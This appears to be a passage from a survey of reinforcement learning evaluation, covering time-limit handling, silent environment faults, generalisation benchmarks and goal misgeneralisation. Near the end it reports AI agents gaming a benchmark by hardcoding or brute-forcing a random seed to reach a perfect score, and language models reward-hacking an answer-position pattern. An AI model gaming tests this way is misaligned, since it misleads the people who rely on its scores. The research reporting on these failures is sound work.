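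Suppose an agent balancing a pole earns 1 point per step, never drops the pole and has a discount factor γ of 0.99. The value of its state is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

When the time limit stops the episode, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a true ending uses a target of 1 instead.

The agent can't learn to expect this, because its observations normally don't include the time. A balanced pole looks the same in the middle of an episode as at the end, so the network receives conflicting targets for the same state and settles on a compromise. If every state looks alike and the limit is T steps, one target in T leaves out the future, and the estimate V settles where

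V = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − 1/T) × V

With a limit of 1,000 steps, V is about 91, which may do little harm. With a limit of 100 steps, it is about 50, half the true value. An algorithm can also make the opposite mistake and treat a fall as a time limit. It then adds the value of future steps that will never happen, so falling seems to lose little or no reward.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) recommends different remedies for two situations. If the task itself lasts a fixed time, the agent should observe how much time remains. If the limit is there only to make training practical, the algorithm should add the estimated value of the last state, as in the target of 100 above. In the paper's experiments, handling time limits correctly made existing algorithms perform better and train more stably.

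Gym's maintainers split the "done" flag into "terminated" and "truncated", which became the default in version 0.26. They asserted in the Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning algorithms were incorrect because they confused termination with truncation.

The flags alone don't solve the problem, because the algorithm also needs the last observation of a truncated episode. Researchers often run many copies of an environment at once, and the software resets each copy automatically when its episode ends. Gym used to do this within the same step, so the observation it returned belonged to the next episode, and the algorithm had to look up the real last observation elsewhere. According to the Gymnasium release notes, programmers often skipped the extra computation this required, assuming that episodes only end by termination. Gymnasium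 1.0 delayed the reset until the next step, which avoids the lookup but requires the algorithm to ignore the false step that joins the end of one episode to the start of the next. Since version 1.1, users have been able to choose between these modes.

### Faults between the environment and the trainer

The trainer is the program that collects experience and updates the policy. It may run in a different process or on a different computer from the environment, and values passed between them can become wrong without causing an error message. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) introduced such faults to find out which checks detect them.

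They trained PPO agents on Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Pusher with up to 23 kinds of fault. One fault replaced an observation with the one from the previous step, while others set rewards to zero or reported a time limit as a termination. Each fault altered either a single value, 1% of the values it could affect, or all of them. On Pendulum, they also tested rates of 0.1% and 10%. Running each combination with three random seeds produced 900 faulty runs.

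Gou and Lu applied two checks to the learning curves. The first, which they had previously relied on, required the return to improve by a fixed amount during training. The second flagged any run whose final return was more than three standard deviations from the average of ten fault-free runs. Of the 900 faulty runs, 728 passed both checks. When Gou and Lu then tested the final policies in a fault-free environment, 723 of those 728 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free agents.

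Another 106 runs produced policies that scored below this line, and all of them failed at least one learning-curve check. The checks therefore missed only five of the 111 clearly worse policies. Learning curves are reasonably good for detecting faults that ruin an agent, but poor for detecting faults in general.

Chance variation hides the rest. A single altered value slightly changes the next update to the network, so the agent acts a little differently and collects different experience from then on. The effect on the final return is about as large as that of a new random seed:

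| Task | Median change in final return from one altered value | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 15 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 146 |
| Hopper | 197 | 259 |
| Pusher | 0.7 | 1.9 |

A moderate fault is very hard to spot in a score because the random seed alone can change the score substantially. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the same algorithm on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms.

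A fault can falsify the results even when the policy is fine. In the most extreme case, Gou and Lu set every reward to zero. The trainer's log then showed a return of 0, the best possible score on Pendulum and Pusher, although the Pendulum agents actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. If a smaller error in the recorded rewards affected only one of two algorithms being compared, it would look like a difference between the algorithms.

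### Checking the run instead of the score

Gou and Lu mainly propose a step ledger. One wrapper records every observation, action, reward and episode end at the environment, another records what the trainer sent and received, and a program compares the two records step by step. They tested this on three of the four tasks. The ledger detected the fault in all 585 faulty runs and identified the step and the type of value where each fault began.

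This success rate is not surprising, since they define these faults as differences between the two sides. The ledger raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault, and on Pendulum it added a median of 3% to the training time. It also worked with the environment on a laptop and the trainer on a workstation. Its main drawback is the storage it needs, about 150 megabytes per run on Hopper.

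Each check has different blind spots:

| Check | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | Logged returns with a threshold or with fault-free runs | Most faults that leave the agent able to learn |
| Clean evaluation | The final policy's score with those of fault-free agents | Faults that changed the run or its log but not the agent's skill |
| Final weights | The trained network with one from a fault-free run with the same seed | Errors in the log or in values that training never used |
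| Episode record | Episode counts, lengths and returns at the environment with the trainer's log | Wrong observations and actions, and time limits reported as terminations |
| Step ledger | Every value on both sides | Errors inside the environment or in the trainer's log |

Comparing final weights also requires runs to be exactly repeatable, which usually limits the comparison to one computer. On Hopper, the comparison missed 12 runs in which the fault had changed the last observation before a fall. The trainer did not use that observation because no rewards follow a fall, so the fault did not affect training. The trainer would have used it if the episode had ended at a time limit instead.

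In one of Gymnasium 1.3's automatic reset modes, the wrapper that records episode statistics omitted from its log the first reward of every episode after the first in each copy of the environment. Gou and Lu demonstrated this with an environment that gives rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 over five steps. The wrapper correctly logged a return of 15 and a length of 5 for the first episodes, but a return of 14 and a length of 4 for later ones. The Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* on reset modes lists the wrapper as compatible with this mode.

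The agents still received the right rewards, so the fault did not affect training and would not have shown up in a step ledger. It would have shown up in an episode record. The fault is easy to overlook because one missing reward barely changes the return of a long episode. Gymnasium 1.4 fixed it.

Gou and Lu list similar faults in other libraries. One version of PettingZoo, a library for environments with several agents, rounded some continuous actions to whole numbers, and one version of Tianshou discarded the rewards an agent earned while its opponent moved. These examples don't show how common such faults are. The experiments used only one algorithm, on tasks that give a reward at every step. Gou and Lu caution that undetected faults might do more harm where rewards are rare.

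### An audit of 350 release pairs

A step ledger can't detect an error inside the environment, because both sides would record the same wrong value. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) therefore compared the simulators directly in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*. They took 350 pairs of releases of Gym, Gymnasium and MuJoCo's Python interface, covering 11 environments, and ran both releases in each pair from the same starting state with the same actions.

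The comparisons showed no evidence that the physics had changed. The 275 pairs from simple control tasks gave bit-for-bit identical numbers. Among the 75 MuJoCo pairs, those from four of the five environments differed by at most 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, the kind of rounding difference that appears when a recompiled program performs its calculations in a different order.

In the fifth, InvertedDoublePendulum, rounding error made 13 pairs of runs drift far apart. The runs in each pair differed by no more than 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step, but the system is chaotic, and the gap grows about tenfold every 32 steps, so it becomes visible after several hundred steps. Comparing only the ends of the runs would have wrongly suggested a change in the physics.

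This result is compatible with the changes described earlier because the upright bonus is part of the reward, not the physics. The method also does not cover walking robots that make frequent contact with the ground, so the audit is weak evidence about Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid.

The audit did find an old fault in Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also tested equations that should hold whatever the agent does. In Reacher, the fingertip's position can be calculated from the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's two segments. The reported position differed from the calculated one by about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is tiny but far larger than a rounding error. The environment read the angles after the physics engine had updated them, but took the fingertip position from an earlier stage of the calculation. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael added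 one command to refresh the position, the difference fell to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

They conclude that the stale reading does not change anyone's scores. It was present in all six software installations they tested, so comparing releases could not have revealed it. In version 5 of Ant and Humanoid, the Farama Foundation had already corrected a related fault that left the positions reported alongside the observations one simulation step behind.

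Tests based on physical laws work only if the simulator obeys those laws closely enough. Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum, should conserve energy when no motor is acting. With the time step that Gymnasium uses, its energy drifts by about 0.36%, and because of this drift the energy test missed even a 30% error in a segment's mass or length. With a time step a quarter as long, the same test could detect an error of 0.1%. The direct comparison of releases doesn't have this limitation and detected a 1% error in a segment's length at the normal time step.

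Learning is even less sensitive to such errors. In another experiment, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave Acrobot agents an extra reward based on the pendulum's energy, which helped them learn faster. Doubling the mass in the model used to calculate that energy barely changed how quickly the agents learned.

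## Tests on unseen levels: Sonic, CoinRun, Procgen and altered Atari games

As the maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed, an agent's score on its training levels can reflect memorisation as well as skill. The generalisation gap measures how much of that score is lost on new levels when the agent can't learn any further:

gap = average score on training levels − average score on unseen levels

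In the simplest mazes, the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels was 2.2 points for agents trained on 10 levels and zero for agents trained on 10,000. A standard Atari experiment can't measure this gap because it has no second set of levels.

### The Retro Contest

OpenAI's Retro Contest of 2018 used Sonic the Hedgehog, a series with many levels that share the same rules. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) describe the contest's benchmark in *Gotta Learn Fast*. They took 58 levels from three Sonic games and held back 11 for testing. The test levels mostly reuse scenery and objects from the training levels but have different layouts. An agent earns up to 9,000 points for getting to the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for doing so quickly.

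The agent may practise on each test level for a million steps (about 18 hours of play), and its score is the average over that period. The benchmark therefore measures how quickly an agent learns a new level, not how well it plays one at first sight. PPO scored 1,489 with no earlier training and 3,128 after training on the other 47 levels. Four people averaged 7,438 after two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level. On custom levels built for the contest, OpenAI found that pre-training nearly doubled PPO's score, but it remained far below the human score.

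Agents that practise on the test level can memorise it. Nichol and colleagues also tested JERK, a script that ignores the screen. It runs and jumps to the right, backs up when it gets stuck, and replays its best-scoring action sequences more and more often. JERK scored 1,904, more than PPO without pre-training. The benchmark added randomness only by delaying a quarter of the actions by one frame.

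The contest's 229 teams made about 20 submissions each, and each time they received a score and a video from the same five levels. They could have tuned their programs to those levels, so OpenAI tested the top ten entries on 11 new levels made by skilled designers. The ranking changed only a little.

The winning team scored 4,692 out of a theoretical 10,000 with an improved version of pre-trained PPO. The runner-up scored 4,446 with a tuned version of Rainbow and no pre-training. Even in a contest about transferring experience, careful tuning could help more than pre-training. The runner-up's tuning added 948 points to the 3,498 that OpenAI's own Rainbow had scored, whereas OpenAI's pre-training had added only 345.

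### CoinRun

Forty-seven training levels were too few for agents to generalise well. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that generates each level from a numerical seed. The agent starts at the far left and has to reach a coin, which is always at the far right, without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. There are about 4.3 billion seeds, so a random test level is almost certainly new to the agent.

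Cobbe and colleagues trained some PPO agents on 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. They used both the small neural network common in Atari research and a deeper one from IMPALA, a 2018 training system. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Unseen | Gap | Deeper network: training | Unseen | Gap |
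|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

With 100 training levels, the deeper network did no better on new levels than the small one. With 4,000, it did almost as well on new levels as on training levels, while the small network still had a gap of nearly 12 points between the two. An even larger network did better still, but further increases in size helped less.

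The gap between training and test scores can mislead unless both scores are reported, since an agent that failed every level would have no gap. As the number of training levels rose from 500 to 4,000, the small network's gap shrank by 15.5 points, but half of that came from a worse score on the training levels.

The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

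Cobbe and colleagues then trained the deeper network on 500 levels with four kinds of regularisation, which makes a network less likely to memorise its training data. They tried a penalty on large network weights, dropout (switching off random parts of the network), covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles, and batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network). All four improved generalisation. Combining three of them helped only slightly more than using one, which suggests that they address similar causes.

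In Cobbe and colleagues' tests, making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these methods. However, the agents with random actions trained for twice as many steps as those with the weight penalty, so the comparison isn't entirely even. Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit of random actions to vary greatly between environments, and sticky actions had not helped the agents in Zhang and colleagues' mazes.

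### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen, including CoinRun. A level's seed determines its layout, its artwork, and where and when objects appear. Each level is deterministic, so an agent could memorise it, but the large number of levels is meant to make this useless. Agents train on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, and on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode. In both modes, the test draws from the full range of levels.

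To average across games, Cobbe and colleagues put each score R on a common scale:

normalised score = (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

Rmax is roughly the best achievable score, and Rmin is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. In the hard version of CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points and Rmin is 5, so a blind agent gets the coin in about half the levels. An agent that solves 67% of new levels therefore has a normalised score of only 0.34.

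Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In a few games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on all levels. Training scores often also rose once there were enough training levels, probably because the extra levels included easy ones that taught skills useful on the hard ones. Larger networks again learned faster and generalised better, while the small Atari network almost completely failed to learn.

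Another experiment imitated Atari training. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent advanced to the next only when it succeeded. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels. Their scores collapsed when Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, and the researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. The experiment shows that steady progress through a fixed sequence is poor evidence of skill, though it doesn't prove that Atari agents are equally narrow, because many Atari games have less varied levels.

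### Changing the rules of Atari games

Atari games have no level generator, but many let the player choose among modes and difficulty settings. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used these settings to create test environments. They trained DQN on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames and tested it on nine other versions. The table shows results for five of those nine, along with the score of an agent trained on the altered version and the score for repeating the single best action.

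| Altered version | Default game | Altered game | Trained on altered game | One action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic, with buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders: shields move | 699 | 259 | 754 | 193 |

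In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and moving up while avoiding cars works in every version. DQN, trained on the default game, had evidently learned something more specific, because it scored 0.2 in the version with buses, far less than an agent that repeats one action regardless of traffic. Its score on this version rose early in training, then fell as it became more specialised in the default game.

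Regularisation raised that score from 0.2 to 5.8 but lowered the Breakout score from 43 to 31. Regularisation was more useful as preparation for further training. After another 50 million frames on the version with buses, the regularised agent scored 25.4, compared with 7.5 for an agent trained only on that version for 100 million frames.

Several of these modes are harder than the default, which could explain part of the losses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. The paper's tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory during play and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games.

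In Pong, for example, the computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its position reveals the ball's height. Earlier work found that agents rely on this cue. In one HackAtari variation, the opponent stands still after it returns the ball, which should make it easier to beat. The table shows scores before and after this and other changes.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
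| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

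Blüml and colleagues express each change in performance relative to random play. If random play loses Pong by 21 points in both versions, DQN's lead over random play shrinks from 40 points to 6, a drop of 85%. IMPALA was the most robust of the standard algorithms but still lost more than half of its lead on 10 of the 15 games in the main comparison.

To check that the changes did not make the games harder, the researchers had about 130 people play the same 15 games. Human scores rose on 13, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. But people played each variation for 15 minutes and could learn as they went, which the agents could not. This makes the study weaker as a direct comparison of people and agents than as evidence that most of the changes were easy to cope with.

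The results also include several kinds of failure. In Pong, the agents relied on a cue that happened to accompany the ball. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her joey, but the agents had learned to collect points by fighting enemies, and they scored almost nothing once the enemies were removed. They were pursuing the reward they had trained on, so this failure exposes a loophole in the game's scoring, much like the one in CoastRunners. The colour changes are harder to interpret because a new colour can make an object resemble something else in greyscale.

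Some agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but most rule changes still affected them. The best one, which chose its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games.

HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in its memory. *JAXtari* (October 2026) avoids this limit by rewriting the games, 45 so far, as ordinary source code, so researchers can move the ladders in Kangaroo or turn a bonus into a penalty. In tests on 15 of the games, PPO agents trained on the normal versions did worse under most of the changes and rarely did better. Some of these drops mean little, because an agent that learned to shoot will lose points if a new rule punishes shooting. The developers accept that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation, and they recommend reporting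 changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately.

### New seeds from the same generator

CoinRun and Procgen test agents on new levels, but these come from the same generator as the training levels. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*, about a contest with procedurally generated floors, calls this weak or within-distribution generalisation. A feature shared by every generated level, such as the coin's position in CoinRun, is as useful to the agent in the test as in training.

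A gap near zero therefore rules out memorisation of individual levels. If the test score is also high, the agent can play the levels this generator produces. But these results don't show which of the levels' common features the agent relies on, or how well it would play levels from another source. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which success on human-designed levels depended strongly on the generator used in training.

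Altered games can expose this kind of reliance because they change something that was constant during training. Testing on ordinary Pong could not have revealed that agents relied on the opponent, since the opponent follows the ball in every game. But each alteration tests only the features it changes, and researchers first have to suspect that agents rely on those features. Blüml and colleagues also warn that agents may overfit to the HackAtari variations if the benchmark becomes popular. Researchers could reduce that risk by keeping some variations secret until the final test, as OpenAI did with its last 11 Sonic levels.

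## Regular patterns in level generators: the CoinRun coin

A level generator varies only what its programmer chose to vary. CoinRun's generator randomizes the number and type of platform sections, the positions of the crates, and the positions and types of the obstacles. It doesn't randomize the coin's position, so the coin is at the far right in all of its billions of levels.

As a result, an agent that aims for the coin and an agent that aims for the right-hand end of the level both get 10 points in every level they survive, including levels that weren't in the training set.

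### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin to distinguish the goal of reaching it from the goal of reaching the end of the level. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

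The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a changed environment keeps its abilities but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence, though not much.

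"Go right" and "go to the end wall" also earn the same reward in training. To tell them apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. PPO also trains a critic, a second output of the network that estimates the value of each state but does not choose actions. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were parts of the same network.

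Inspecting the network only on ordinary levels could have been misleading about the agent's goal. In an earlier study of a CoinRun agent, the critic appeared to assign value to the coin. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) applied the same tools to levels with a moved coin and found that the critic generally no longer did so. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier study, commented that these levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun, so more than the coin's position had changed. He still had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

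### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. They trained agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and when they moved it, the agents went to the corner anyway. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

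In another maze experiment, the agent had to identify its target by appearance because position did not help. It trained on mazes where the target was a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is clearly wrong, since the training reward did not favour colour or shape.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Collecting keys earned no reward by itself. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

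### How little a rare exception costs

Suppose the coin lies somewhere else in a fraction p of the training levels. An agent that ignores it loses at most 10 points in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss per level is at most

10 × p

If p is 2%, the loss is at most 0.2 points out of 10. In the earlier CoinRun experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, the deeper network lost about as much by failing 2% of levels. If p is 0.1%, the loss is 0.01 points, which is easy to miss among random variation in training. The loss is even smaller if the agent sometimes runs into the coin by accident.

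Even so, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to make Langosco and colleagues' agents much better at pursuing it. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels, and in each of them the agent earns 10 points if it finds the coin and none if it doesn't. An agent can therefore learn from exceptions that lower its average reward only slightly, if it meets enough of them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the arithmetic. It scales returns to between 0 and 1 and assumes that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal can meet that standard if exceptions make up no more than a fraction ε of the training levels.

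The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy, so the paper also reports experiments in small mazes. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels needed exceptions in about 10% of levels to learn the right goal when the cheese usually lay in a corner, but only about 1% when it usually lay on a dish. The share of exceptions a designer needs evidently depends on the game.

### Other patterns in generated levels

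The generators of the other Procgen games also have regularities, according to Cobbe and colleagues' descriptions. In Ninja, the mushroom that earns the reward is always at the end of the level. In Climber, the final platform always has a star. In Leaper, where the player crosses roads and then a river, levels with more lanes of traffic tend to have more lanes of water.

Some patterns come from the generation method. CaveFlyer and Jumper use cellular automata, which start from a grid of cells and repeatedly update each cell according to its neighbours. A typical rule turns a cell into rock if most of its neighbours are rock, which merges scattered blocks into smooth caves. As a result, every level has a similar texture, even when the layouts are very different.

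Other patterns keep levels playable. Jumper never puts two obstacles side by side, because that could block the way. An agent could learn that the space next to a spike is safe, and this would hold in every training and test level.

One rough way to detect such patterns is to train an agent that can't see the screen, as Cobbe and colleagues did to set the bottom of their scoring scale. Their blind agent found the cheese in about 40% of levels in the hard version of Maze and the carrot in 10% of levels in Jumper. However, a blind agent can also score well because many levels are very easy, and this test can miss patterns that an agent has to see to use.

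### Scoreboards, backgrounds and seeds

An agent can also rely on parts of the picture that are irrelevant to the task. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) examined agents trained on the 47 Sonic levels from OpenAI's benchmark. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard, as well as clouds and other background objects.

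The timer is useful because the game is largely deterministic. If an agent always takes the same route, it can use the time to work out where it is and what to do next. Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average scores on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger one. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains are probably real. But they are modest, so the scoreboard was only a small part of what kept these agents from generalising.

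Song and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model:

observation = h(f(s), g(s))

Here s is the true state of the game. The function f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the player and the enemies, while g produces features whose meaning changes from level to level, such as the background. The function h combines the two into one picture. If the agent trains on a single level where either set of features is enough to work out the best action, it can base its decisions on f, on g or on any mixture of the two and get the same training score. Only the policy that relies entirely on f will work as well on other levels.

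The coin has a fixed position in CoinRun, but in Sonic the same timer reading corresponds to a different place in each level. Testing on new levels therefore exposes a Sonic agent that relies on the timer.

Seeds can also be a weakness. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a programming task in which AI agents had to write an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The seed for the payoffs was visible on the command line, and one agent wrote it, 42, into its program. Another tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round's data, then calculated the hidden payoffs and chose the best option every time. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for an honest algorithm. The suggested remedy is to draw seeds from a cryptographic source, which has too many possibilities to search.

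An agent that can control a game's random numbers can exploit them even if the seed is hidden. In Pokémon Red, the Game Boy's random numbers depend on which buttons the player presses and when, so a player who repeats the same inputs gets the same game. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an agent could learn a sequence of inputs that makes a strong Pokémon appear and catches it on the first attempt. It proposes random button presses after each reset, similar to the no-op starts in Atari.

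### Ways to break the pattern

The most direct fix is to randomise each factor independently. *Driver Dojo* (2022), a driving benchmark, uses separate random number generators for the road map and the traffic. Researchers can limit the number of maps and traffic situations separately, but changing either limit also changes which maps and situations appear.

Choosing level features independently can produce impossible levels. Discarding those levels brings back some of the correlation, because certain combinations never appear. Randomising can also make a task easier to finish early. In CoinRun, a coin near the start ends the episode before the agent has practised the rest of the level. This might explain why agents died or got stuck more often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins, a pattern noticed by a reader of jbkjr and Langosco.

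Another response is to build test levels that break a correlation, as the moved coin does. Like the altered Atari games and randomisation, this covers only patterns that somebody already suspects. A readable policy can sometimes reveal a pattern that nobody suspected, though few policies are small enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree on a small grid task where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree's rules amounted to following the wall and not stepping into lava. A new tree trained on levels with random positions solved those levels too.

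A third approach is to have a program search for levels that the agent handles badly. It usually ranks levels by regret:

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

If an agent ignores a coin in the middle of a level, its regret is 10, so the search selects more levels like that one. In an impossible level, the best return is also zero, so the regret is zero and the search does not select it.

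In theory, minimizing the agent's worst-case regret solves the problem for every level the generator can make. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole level, so a perfect policy has zero regret on every level. If training reduces the agent's worst-case regret to a small ε, its average regret on any mixture of these levels is also at most ε. The agent therefore can't lose much reward on average by pursuing the wrong goal, however common the levels that break the usual pattern become.

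The practical methods are less reliable. Jiang (2023) describes several in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*. Prioritized Level Replay keeps a list of levels the agent has seen and returns to those where the agent has the most left to learn. On the easy version of Procgen, it significantly reduced the generalisation gap in 7 of the 16 games. ACCEL also edits the levels on its list to create new ones.

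Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested versions of both methods in their mazes. All the versions learned the right goal when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of levels, while ordinary random training needed about 10%. When ACCEL was given the best possible return for each level, it still worked when such levels were as rare as one in 100,000.

The program usually has to estimate that best return, for example as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. If the agent has never touched the coin there, its best and current returns are both zero. The estimated regret is then zero, although the true regret is 10, and the search discards a level it should keep. In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random training. No search can find a moved coin if neither the generator nor the edits can move it.

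Searching for hard levels can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose icy tracks are harder to drive on, and the agent can't see the ice. If the search selects mostly icy tracks, the agent will drive too cautiously on ordinary ones. Jiang calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift.

### A wrong goal or an ambiguous reward?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats CoinRun as a case where the designers specified the goal correctly and the agent learned a different one. The agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. CoinRun differs from CoastRunners, where the boat scored highly by circling, because the CoinRun agent scores badly on its own training reward when the coin is moved.

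Langosco and colleagues support this reading with a formal test. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the agent were reacting to its surroundings by a fixed rule. On scripted paths in a small grid, the test gave paths to the goal's old position a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, against 7% for aimless wandering that sometimes met a memorised route. The test becomes impractical in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition also requires a low reward without defining "low".

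Another reading is that the agent made no mistake, because the reward was ambiguous on the levels it saw. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that even if every training label is correct, two policies can both be optimal in training and behave differently elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues accept that their CoinRun and maze tasks are underspecified in this sense.

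The two readings are compatible, because the reward rule covers a moved coin but the training levels never include one. The second reading is more useful to someone building an environment because it shows that the levels are what to change. But it can't explain why an agent picks one equally rewarded goal over another.

Experiments with language models show that this choice depends on the learner as well as the reward. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice maths problems where the correct answer was always option A. When they shuffled the options, a 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% for the same model trained on shuffled options. Larger models from the same family mostly kept solving the problems, despite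 training on the same reward.

Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. The habit could also persist after the ambiguity was removed. Mishra and colleagues trained the models for 200 more steps with shuffled options, but in two of three runs the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. That test had only 50 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

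In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for rules that predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Each agent's preferences were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which object in a new pair it would reach more often about 90% of the time. Agents also kept some preference for features of their first target after training on the second. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour, so a designer can't yet assume which of two matching features an agent will use.

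## Benchmark claims that rest on access to the simulator

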